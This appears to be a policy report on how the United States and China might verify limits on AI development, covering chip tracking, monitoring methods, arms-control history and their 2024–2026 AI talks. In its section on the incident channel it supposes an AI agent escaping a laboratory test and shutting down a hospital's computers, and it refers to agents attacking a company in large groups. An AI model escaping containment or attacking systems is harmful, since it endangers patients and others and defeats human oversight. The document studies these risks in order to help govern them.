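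| Limit on a training run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Chips for the same capability two years later | Power two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 290,000 | 290 MW | 32,000 | 32 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 MW | 3,200 | 3.2 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | 320 | 0.3 MW |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.3 MW | 32 | 0.03 MW |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for verifying AI agreements. Only four name a ceiling for training runs. Two set it at 10²⁷ floating-point operations, one at 10²⁵, and MIRI's at 10²⁴. Breaking the highest of these limits today would take one of the world's larger data centres, while breaking MIRI's would take only a few hundred chips.

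### Finding the chips

The methods differ in which of the four questions they help to answer, and in how soon inspectors could rely on them.

| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Feasible for new chips, incomplete for old ones |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Usable now above about 10 MW |
| Power records | Large, constant electricity use | Usable now where the grid operator cooperates |
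| On-site inspection | Number of chips, their connections, tampering | Usable now, but labour-intensive |
| Chips that report location or use | Where a chip is and what it computes | Not yet secure against a hostile state |
| Sensors and recorders beside the chips | Whether activity matches declarations | Needs development and testing |
| Training records | How a model came about | Workable in outline, but still open to forgery |
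| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of violation | Could start soon, reliability unknown |
| Intelligence agencies | Any kind of violation | In use, reliability unknown |

A registry would record each AI chip at the factory and track it to its data centre, where inspectors could check a random sample. Very few companies would have to take part, mainly TSMC, the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML, which is the only maker of the lithography machines that leading factories use. But a registry that relied on these companies would not cover the chips that China makes for itself, and counting those would require access to Chinese factories.

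Existing chips are harder to account for. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers using public information have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owns them. They have traced another 1.12 million to China but not to a particular owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work would trace much of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for more than 300 clusters of 2,900 chips. Most of these are surely in ordinary commercial use, and others were smuggled, but a registry could not rule out that some were in a secret project.

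Satellite images can help find large data centres, which need cooling equipment that is unusual for buildings of their size. In one public test, an automated search recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. Still, the example run of 2,900 chips falls well below the 10-megawatt threshold. A run of 10²⁷ operations would stay above it for about three years, even as algorithms improved.

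Electricity records have similar limits. They can help identify data centres, which draw power day and night, while offices and shops use much less after closing. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, few enough to visit one by one. But there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and a great many factories and hospitals use as much power. The Chinese state also owns the country's main grid companies, so it could hide the bills of its own projects.

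All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines one suggested hiding place, starting from the fact that nobody knows whether underwater data centers could work at the scale of frontier training. Baker and colleagues point out that an unusual building needs specialist contractors, whose employees may talk about it.

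### Checking what known chips do

Inspectors on site can count chips, compare serial numbers with the registry, see how the machines are connected and look for broken seals. If they visit during construction, they can also check that the plans show every room. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does similar work at nuclear plants. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this kind of inspection as "currently deployable", but says that the strictest audits, which involve visiting at short notice and destroying sample hardware to test it, are not yet feasible.

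Counting chips does not show what they are computing. Embedded evaluators can see more of the work, but only at companies that let them in. The other methods try to get this information from the machines themselves.

A chip could show roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. A chip in Shanghai would need at least about 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. The chip would sign its answer with a secret key so that no other machine could reply for it. If a chip stopped answering, inspectors would have a reason to visit.

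Chips could also certify what they compute. Many already have "secure boot", which lets a chip start only with approved software, and that software could sign a record of every job. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets an inspector test a model without seeing its weights and without showing the developer the test. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic. Chip-based certification offers the clearest view of a chip's work, but Baker and colleagues doubt that present chips could withstand attacks by a determined state. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Many hardware flaws also cannot be fixed without replacing the chip, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

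Trust is a further problem. Beijing would have to believe that American-designed chips were not also sending data to American intelligence, and Washington would have the same worry about Huawei's chips. Separate meters installed beside the chips avoid some of this problem, because both governments could examine a simple meter much more thoroughly than a processor with billions of parts. They could also add the meters to existing data centres.

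Inspectors could use power meters to check how many chips a company is using. If the company declares work that should occupy 60 per cent of its chips but the building draws enough power for 90 per cent, inspectors would have reason to ask questions. But in a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 5 per cent margin of error could hide 5,000 chips, enough to complete the example run in 58 days. Meters therefore work well only for limits set far above what such a margin could conceal.

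Other devices would record the data that chips exchange. The closer the recorder is to the chips, the more it captures, but recording everything would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes the simpler option of recording at the link between the whole data centre and the outside world. Inspectors could then compare a record of everything that enters and leaves with the company's declarations, without having to trust the chips inside.

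Shavit's training records let an inspector check how a model was trained. The developer saves the weights at intervals, along with the data and code used in between. The inspector picks a few intervals at random, reruns them on trusted machines and checks that each one leads from the earlier weights to the later ones. This takes a small fraction of the computing power used in the original run. A dishonest developer might still fake records that pass, so researchers are working on further tests.

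Snapshots from the chips would help to show whether the records are complete. Suppose that a company has 100,000 declared chips and uses 2,900 of them for a secret run. If each of those chips holds a snapshot from the run, inspectors who examine 100 chips at random will find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − 0.029)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

Sampling therefore makes it risky to misuse declared chips, but it does nothing to find undeclared ones.

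Both governments would need to trust the equipment, so it matters who develops it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, calls for verification research that both sides trust. It sorts the methods into oversight, proof and infrastructure, and finds that they vary in maturity and need more testing. The researchers cannot commit either government, but they can settle technical disputes before diplomats have to.

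### People who know

A large AI project needs many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's on the first Gemini models lists 1,254. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94 per cent. With 20 people, it would be 18 per cent. Assuming independence is optimistic, since a government would choose its staff for loyalty and watch them closely.

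Baker and colleagues suggest that employees meet inspectors regularly in person, so that a whistleblower does not stand out. They also suggest showing employees some of their employer's declarations, so that they can recognise a false one. Rewards and anonymity would help. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology and could start sooner than most of the alternatives. But the Chinese Communist Party is very unlikely to let foreign inspectors interview engineers alone, and the US government would be reluctant to allow it at a laboratory with military contracts. AI models also now write much of the code, so a project needs fewer people and there are fewer who could report a violation.

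Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other country's permission, by intercepting communications, breaking into networks and recruiting informers. The IAEA has often learned of violations from such agencies. But a government may find it hard to publish the evidence without exposing its source, and other countries may doubt an accusation if they can't see the evidence.

Several imperfect methods can be combined to make detection more likely. If three methods each had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a hidden data centre and failed independently, together they would expose it 66 per cent of the time. As the earlier payoff examples showed, a chance of detection well short of certainty can remove the gain from cheating. But adding methods helps only if they address the same question, and even excellent checks on a declared training run do not make a hidden data centre easier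 to find.

### What counting chips would miss

The most serious weakness of compute limits is that algorithms keep improving. Baker and colleagues therefore conclude that verification probably cannot prevent a particular capability forever. Governments can use it to monitor the most advanced models while they prepare defences against capabilities that will eventually require little compute. That is enough for a slowdown with a fixed term, but a ban lasting decades would also require governments to restrict research, as Scher and colleagues propose.

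Developers are also getting better at dividing training among many places. Satellites and inspections of suspicious buildings lose much of their value if no single site is large. A chip registry would lose less value because it tracks chips wherever they go, but it would need the cooperation of every country where they might be. Whistleblowing would also lose less value because a dispersed project still needs staff.

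A cap on large training runs would also miss gains from post-training and from running finished models in new ways. To cover those, inspectors would have to examine how companies use their models, including for AI research.

Amodei's proposal for pacing, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next, is much milder than a ceiling on training but harder to verify. An inspector can check a high ceiling mostly by counting chips, but can check the wait only by learning what people inside the company ask the model to do, which may require more intrusive inspection.

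Inspectors could do nothing about open-weight models that developers have already released, though an agreement could stop the release of more capable ones.

### Why inspection can defeat a deal

Better inspection can make agreement harder to reach, as Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Inspections that reveal enough to confirm that a country is keeping its promise may also reveal how to attack it. If no level of access is both revealing enough for one side and safe enough for the other, the two sides will not reach a deal, even though both would gain from one.

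Their model has one government that may arm in secret and another that watches it. Let λ be the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period and k its cost. G is what success is worth compared with getting caught, S is the total benefit of the deal, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Leaving out the discount on future benefits, a deal can hold only if

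[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the most the cheat can expect to lose, because either success or detection ends the deal. The right side is what it expects to gain. With S = 2, G = 12 and k = 0.1, monitoring must expose at least 50 per cent of failed attempts if an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, and at least 82 per cent if the chance is 15 per cent. Better algorithms raise the detection rate an AI agreement needs, because they let a cheat succeed sooner with fewer chips.

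If the inspected government can safely allow only enough access to expose 70 per cent of attempts to cheat, a deal is possible in the first case but not in the second. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether the country was complying, some level of monitoring would always be enough, however tempting it was to cheat, provided that cheating took time to succeed.

Iraq before the 2003 war is Coe and Vaynman's starkest example. Saddam Hussein had ended his weapons programmes by 1996, yet he obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the office in charge of hiding weapons. That office was also responsible for his personal safety, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as proof that he had weapons. In their mathematical appendix, Coe and Vaynman find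 that without a deal a government stays closed even when its rival knows it is arming, because openness would weaken it in a conflict. So if Beijing refused to let inspectors into its data centres, that alone would not show that it was cheating.

An AI inspector would learn much that is unrelated to compliance. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* gives as examples how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites support national security and how a laboratory organises its training. The inspected government must also consider what a rival's future AI could infer from records that look harmless today. China worries specifically that a full inventory of its chips would help Washington find smuggled ones and identify which Chinese factories to sanction next. The main danger for American companies is the theft of model weights and algorithms.

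War on the Rocks suggests separating the evidence of compliance from everything else and letting the inspected country confirm what inspectors collected. Baker and colleagues describe one way to do this. Sensitive data would go into a sealed computing centre where one government runs the tests and the other controls everything that leaves, so that only a short result such as "pass" gets out. Nobody has shown that such a centre would keep out a hostile intelligence service. A neutral inspectorate could also help, if both sides believed that neither had infiltrated it.

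Governments can avoid the conflict by limiting only what they can already see. In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could watch the shipyards. They failed to limit air forces, because a factory that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers. A data centre of several hundred megawatts is similarly hard to hide while it is being built. Once it is running, however, it could switch from permitted to prohibited work, much as an aircraft factory could switch to bombers.

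### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for nuclear energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb and inspect the rest. No country could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States, the only country with nuclear weapons, would destroy them once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and controls later. Neither side gave way, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

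Inspection was a large part of the disagreement. Foreign inspectors free to travel around the Soviet Union would have seen mines, factories and railways that American bombers might one day attack. The Americans also feared what inspections would reveal. A 1951 CIA report quoted by Coe and Vaynman warned that thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would disclose more American secrets. But in August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he would probably have refused even harmless inspections, so the plan's failure only partly supports Coe and Vaynman's theory.

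The closest parallel between AI and this case is the order of concessions. Under any plan that protects the American lead, China would reveal its chips and accept limits while the United States stayed ahead, much as the Soviet Union would have opened its territory while the United States still had the bomb. The proposals for a single international laboratory also resemble Baruch's planned international authority. The main difference is that the United States had a monopoly on the bomb in 1946, whereas it now leads in AI by months. Beijing therefore has less reason to fear permanent inferiority than Moscow had, and Washington has more to gain from seeing what its rival is doing.

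### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but the missiles covered by the treaty were smaller and moved around on vehicles. The United States therefore proposed inspections at any time and almost anywhere during the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983. The Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors visit the most secret American factories.

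Negotiators found a narrower arrangement after 1985. Inspectors would watch a single missile factory, using a sensor at the exit to detect banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership also came to believe that its generals were using secrecy mainly to hide incompetence. Some violations would have gone undetected, but the US and Soviet governments judged the risk acceptable. They destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991.

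Like the sensor at the factory gate, a recorder on a data centre's outside link checks what passes one point and leaves the rest of the site private. Compliance is harder to check for AI because a banned missile differs physically from a permitted one, but the same chips can switch between forbidden work and serving customers within a day. The treaty also banned a whole class of missiles, so finding even one proved a violation, whereas an AI agreement would leave the chips in place and limit how much work they did.

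Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, as planned, but its ban on missiles stayed in force. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. An AI limit that outlasted its inspections could face the same kind of dispute.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans an entire category of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would still put military and commercial secrets at risk.

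Part of the difficulty is the technology. A War on the Rocks article points out that the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, in a building full of trade secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which the article draws on, argues that arms control is hardest when inspectors cannot easily tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones and the technology is used throughout the civilian economy. Politics mattered too, including disputes over export controls, which would surely come up in any talks with China about AI.

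Frontier training is easier to check than biological research because it still needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Other parts of AI are more like biology in being hard to check. A new algorithm can be sent in an email, a finished model fits on a disk, and a few hundred chips look like any other company's computers. As algorithms improve, more of the important work will become this hard to check, so an agreement that relies on detecting large data centres would be easiest to verify in its first few years.

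An agreement that limits only what is easy to detect can shift activity to what it leaves out, as happened with nuclear testing during the Cold War. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections a year under a complete test ban, and the United States wanted seven. They needed inspections because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests. Both then moved their testing underground and continued for almost three decades. If a first AI agreement covered only giant training runs, developers would have the same reason to shift their effort to smaller runs and other kinds of progress that the agreement did not cover.

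## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

In 2024, under President Biden, the United States and China held one round of AI talks and affirmed that humans should control nuclear weapons. Under President Trump, they have started a new dialogue and promised to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The two governments publish different accounts of what they agreed. They have not begun to negotiate inspections of AI development or any limit that would require inspections.

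### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed at a summit in California in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American side, and a Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese one. The two sides issued no joint statement. The White House called the talks "candid and constructive" and said its officials had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. *Радио Китай* (24 Chasa, 2024), a Bulgarian report based on Chinese state radio, reports that China described the talks as a professional exchange about technological risks and global governance, offered to help develop a global framework and standards, and objected to American restrictions on its AI sector. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

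In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. That May, a State Department official had publicly asked China and Russia to make this commitment, which the United States, Britain and France had already made. China therefore agreed to something Washington wanted, though Beijing probably had no plans to give machines control over launching its nuclear weapons.

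The commitment covers the decision to fire but not the software used to detect an attack. If an AI early-warning system misclassified a satellite launch as an attack, a president with ten minutes to respond would still make the decision, but based on false information. Biden and Xi only called for prudence and responsibility in other military uses of AI.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced a promise to work together on AI guardrails, but very little detail. The Telegraph India's *White House fact sheet on Donald Trump’s China visit highlights Iran deal* covers the American list of results, which included rare earths, 200 Boeing aircraft, and new boards for trade and investment. AI does not appear in its account.

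The September agreements came out of trade talks. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. The report by the state news agency Xinhua, carried in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI, at the end. China's commerce ministry later said the two sides had held the first session of the new dialogue during that round of talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

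The White House announced the dialogue after Xi's visit in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI. China's Foreign Ministry published an eight-point list of results, which Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* summarises. Two days later, ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun explained Beijing's view of the talks, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

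| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next round | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |
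| Place in wider policy | Managing shared risks while staying ahead | A step towards global governance, with the UN at the centre |

The two governments agree on the practical points. They use different names for the technology, but this is mostly harmless because both evidently mean AI in general. The difference would matter in a binding text, since an agreement that used "super intelligence" in its usual sense might not apply to any existing model. The positions in the last row are harder to reconcile, because Guo presented the dialogue as a pathway to global governance under the UN, which the Trump administration rejects.

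Bessent and He Lifeng, who run the dialogue, also lead their countries' trade negotiations. They have direct access to their presidents, which the officials in Geneva lacked. But neither is an AI specialist, and they also have to negotiate over tariffs, soybeans and rare earths. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If it collapses, the AI dialogue could collapse too, or one side could demand a trade concession for continuing the AI talks.

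In September the two governments also promised a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss how to carry out what the presidents had agreed, and in Shanghai later that month for regular talks on safety at sea and in the air. Global Times (2026) reported both meetings but did not mention AI or any signing of the memorandum.

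### Shenzhen and the military understanding

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This Chinese account does not report that Trump agreed.

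BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a firmer result but did not describe the guardrails. Trump told Fox News that both leaders want regulations, but he rejected global regulation in his speech to Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. It is unclear from these remarks what either country had promised to do.

Bessent gave the most specific account the next day in a CNBC interview. By his account, the two presidents want a person to take part every time SI makes "any military decisions", and do not want AI to act on its own in major military actions. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he later restated this as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

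These are different rules. A drone that chose its own target would break a rule about "any military decisions", but a rule about launching major operations would let a general order an invasion and leave every later decision to machines. Bessent was speaking on television, where people word things less carefully than in a treaty. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement, so there is no text to show which rule the presidents meant.

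The two armed forces could also disagree about what counts as human involvement. In a 2022 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, China defined "unacceptable" weapons by several traits, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. By that standard, a weapon with an off switch might be acceptable even if no human approved its targets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. Liao warned that under the pressure of war, commanders without clear limits could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves fifty targets in a minute has little control over the decisions, even though a human is involved in each one.

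For now this is an oral understanding that only one side has described. Beijing does not seem to have denied it, and it fits what Xi said about human control. It is still much weaker than the Lima statement, which both governments put in writing.

### The round due in November

There is no good evidence that the dialogue met again in November. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), from Taiwan, reported on about 21 November that both sides had confirmed a meeting for the 27th and were discussing the agenda and participants. Three days before the planned meeting, a caption in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the round as due in November. Neither side appears to have announced a result by early December.

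The officials may have met quietly, since the September session also received very little publicity. Or Washington may count the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. The Korea Times read the White House's phrase "by November 2026" as an apparent reference to that meeting. But the presidents had only an hour and also had to discuss trade, Iran and Taiwan, so they could not have settled the details that the dialogue was meant to work out.

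Bessent had described the American agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's official summary of the dialogue did not list these subjects. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from an account linked to Chinese state television and known in English as Yuyuan Tantian, gave three possible aims:

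- a common classification of AI risks, with a definition of "major risk";
- rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and on what happens if a government fails to report;
- a wider setting for the talks, in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice.

The first two would be useful to both governments. Bessent's agenda and the Chinese one could also complement each other, since officials would need to agree on which risks are serious before comparing tests for them.

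Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, their fourth meeting of the year. Sky News Arabia's preview (2026) is about trade. American agencies had warned companies that they could lose assets in China for obeying US sanctions or export controls, and China's commerce ministry had accused Washington of double standards. The truce and rare earths are more urgent, so AI may again get only a few sentences.

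### How the incident channel would have to work

Suppose that an AI agent escapes from a test at an American laboratory and shuts down a hospital's computers in Shenzhen. The laboratory would have to notice and tell the US government. Officials would have to judge the incident serious enough to report, and someone with the authority would have to contact a counterpart in Beijing, who would have to answer, believe the message and know whom to alert. If any of these steps failed, the Chinese authorities would be left to guess who had attacked the hospital.

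| Step | What it needs | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| The company tells its government | A legal duty with a short deadline | A California law; Chinese rules on cyberattacks; no general federal duty in the United States |
| The government decides whether to warn | A threshold that both countries accept | Nothing public |
| An office sends the warning | Named staff on duty at all hours, with technical knowledge | Nothing public |
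| The other government responds | An agreed reply and agreed next steps | Nothing public |

Technology policy analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need to make their main AI companies report serious incidents. California's law gives frontier developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the reports go to the state's emergency office, and the law defines most reportable incidents by deaths or injuries. A 15-day deadline is also too slow for incidents like the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's test began on 8 July, and the company disclosed the attack on 21 July. Even if it had discovered the problem on the first day, it could have waited until 23 July to report it.

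Since November 2025, China has required computer network operators to report serious cyber incidents, within an hour if they run critical infrastructure. A Chinese hospital would probably have to report the attack in this example. It is less clear whether a Chinese laboratory would have to report a model that misbehaved during a test but had not yet harmed anyone.

The threshold for a warning is the hardest part to agree on. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country could trigger one. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. The Hugging Face attack would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's, so under Chan's test the most important AI accident of 2026 might never have been reported through the channel. A very low threshold also has a drawback, because officials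 who receive a warning every day stop reading them carefully.

On the public evidence, the channel is still only a plan. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would disclose. Little had changed two months later. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about staff, criteria or what should happen after an alert. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a mechanism, which is weaker than the White House's promise to establish one.

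A useful warning would also have to include some sensitive information. The Chinese hospital would want to know which flaw the agent had exploited so that other hospitals could repair it, but the same details would help anyone planning an attack. Chan thinks cooperation might start with limited, non-sensitive technical information. That would be enough for one side to tell the other that it had caused an accident, but perhaps not enough to prevent another.

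Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government is very unlikely to announce its own attack, so the channel can work only for accidents. A government could also use it to pass off an attack as an accident, so Beijing would have to judge whether an American warning was honest. It would be more likely to believe the warning if several earlier ones had proved true, which is a good reason to report small incidents before a large one happens.

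A working line is useful only if both governments answer it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing declined a call from the US defence secretary. It had suspended several military talks in August 2022 in protest at House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and high-level military contacts resumed only after the 2023 summit in California. China has tended to withhold contact when relations are bad, which is when an incident channel is most valuable. The two governments could reduce this risk by letting technical staff exchange warnings without political approval.

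### Scientists and former officials

Unofficial talks have continued when official ones stopped. Tsinghua University and Brookings have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its leaders, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the retired American general John Allen, called for limits on AI-enabled weapons in 2020, four years before the Lima statement. The dialogue may have helped prepare that statement, but there is no public proof.

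A Cold War case shows more clearly how private scientists can influence governments. In May 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to monitor nuclear test sites in both countries. By July, American seismologists were running instruments in Kazakhstan, where Moscow had long refused foreign monitors. In 1988 the two governments ran their own joint experiment, measuring explosions at each other's test sites. In 1990 they added new rules for on-site measurement to two treaties limiting the size of underground explosions, which they had signed in the 1970s but not ratified, and brought the treaties into force.

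The scientists succeeded partly because one of them, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, advised Mikhail Gorbachev, who already wanted to stop testing. They gave him evidence that monitoring could work. Some Chinese participants in today's unofficial talks also advise their government. An AI equivalent might be a joint trial of power meters or data recorders at an ordinary commercial data centre. This would reveal no secrets about frontier AI and could settle some technical arguments about verification.

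Private contacts can also tell each government what the other might accept. Yuyuan Tantian spoke to participants in the unofficial dialogue, a former OpenAI engineer and Jerry McNerney, a Californian state senator, and found the prospects for cooperation better than a few months earlier. McNerney suggested that California could build trust and set up rules before Washington did. The state can make laboratories report incidents, but it cannot make a treaty with China or run a military hotline. (An account tied to state television has reason to present China as ready and Washington as slow.)

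### Whether talk leads to limits

Only the nuclear and military understandings restrict what either country may do. Both concern the use of weapons, and neither is legally binding or has any means of verification. The Geneva talks, the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the incident channel deal only with communication. None of the promises the two governments have made since 2024 limits which models their companies can train or how fast they can train them.

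Supporters of talking first argue that governments cannot limit a danger they have not defined together. Yuyuan Tantian makes this point about the phrase "major risk", and adds that nobody can build a record of how risks develop without incident reports. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks talking about risk is the most realistic short-term goal. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before they need it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is less hopeful. He told a panel that September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because the United States is ahead and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, demanding limits now would not lead to limits or to talks.

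Supporters can take some encouragement from 2024, when the Lima statement followed the Geneva talks by six months. Honest warnings about embarrassing accidents could also build the confidence needed for a joint slowdown.

The argument against such talks is that they let leaders look responsible without giving anything up. Officials discussed AI's risks in Geneva in May 2024, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on its risks and benefits. During those 28 months, AI agents went from handling tasks of a few minutes to attacking another company in groups of hundreds. Bessent himself said that the military understanding would not affect the competition and American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

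Better communication could make racing more attractive. In the RAND model, a country that accelerates alone gains 1.8 in the example given earlier, and a shared loss of 3 from accidents, misuse and war is enough to make restraint worthwhile if the other side also holds back. If a reliable channel made accidental war much less likely and cut that loss to 1.5, each country would do better by racing, whatever the other did. The channel would still be worth building, since fewer accidental wars would be good in themselves. Its reports might also show both governments that accidents are more common than they thought, which would raise their estimate of the loss.

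Communication probably has to come first, but the governments have not yet used it to prepare a limit. A published threshold, a named office and a deadline for companies would be signs of serious work, and none would slow a laboratory or reveal a secret. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin (2026) that the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent has already put pre-release testing on the American agenda, and China requires a security assessment for many public AI services. If the two governments agreed on even one test that every frontier model had to pass before release, it would be their first agreement to affect how companies release these models.
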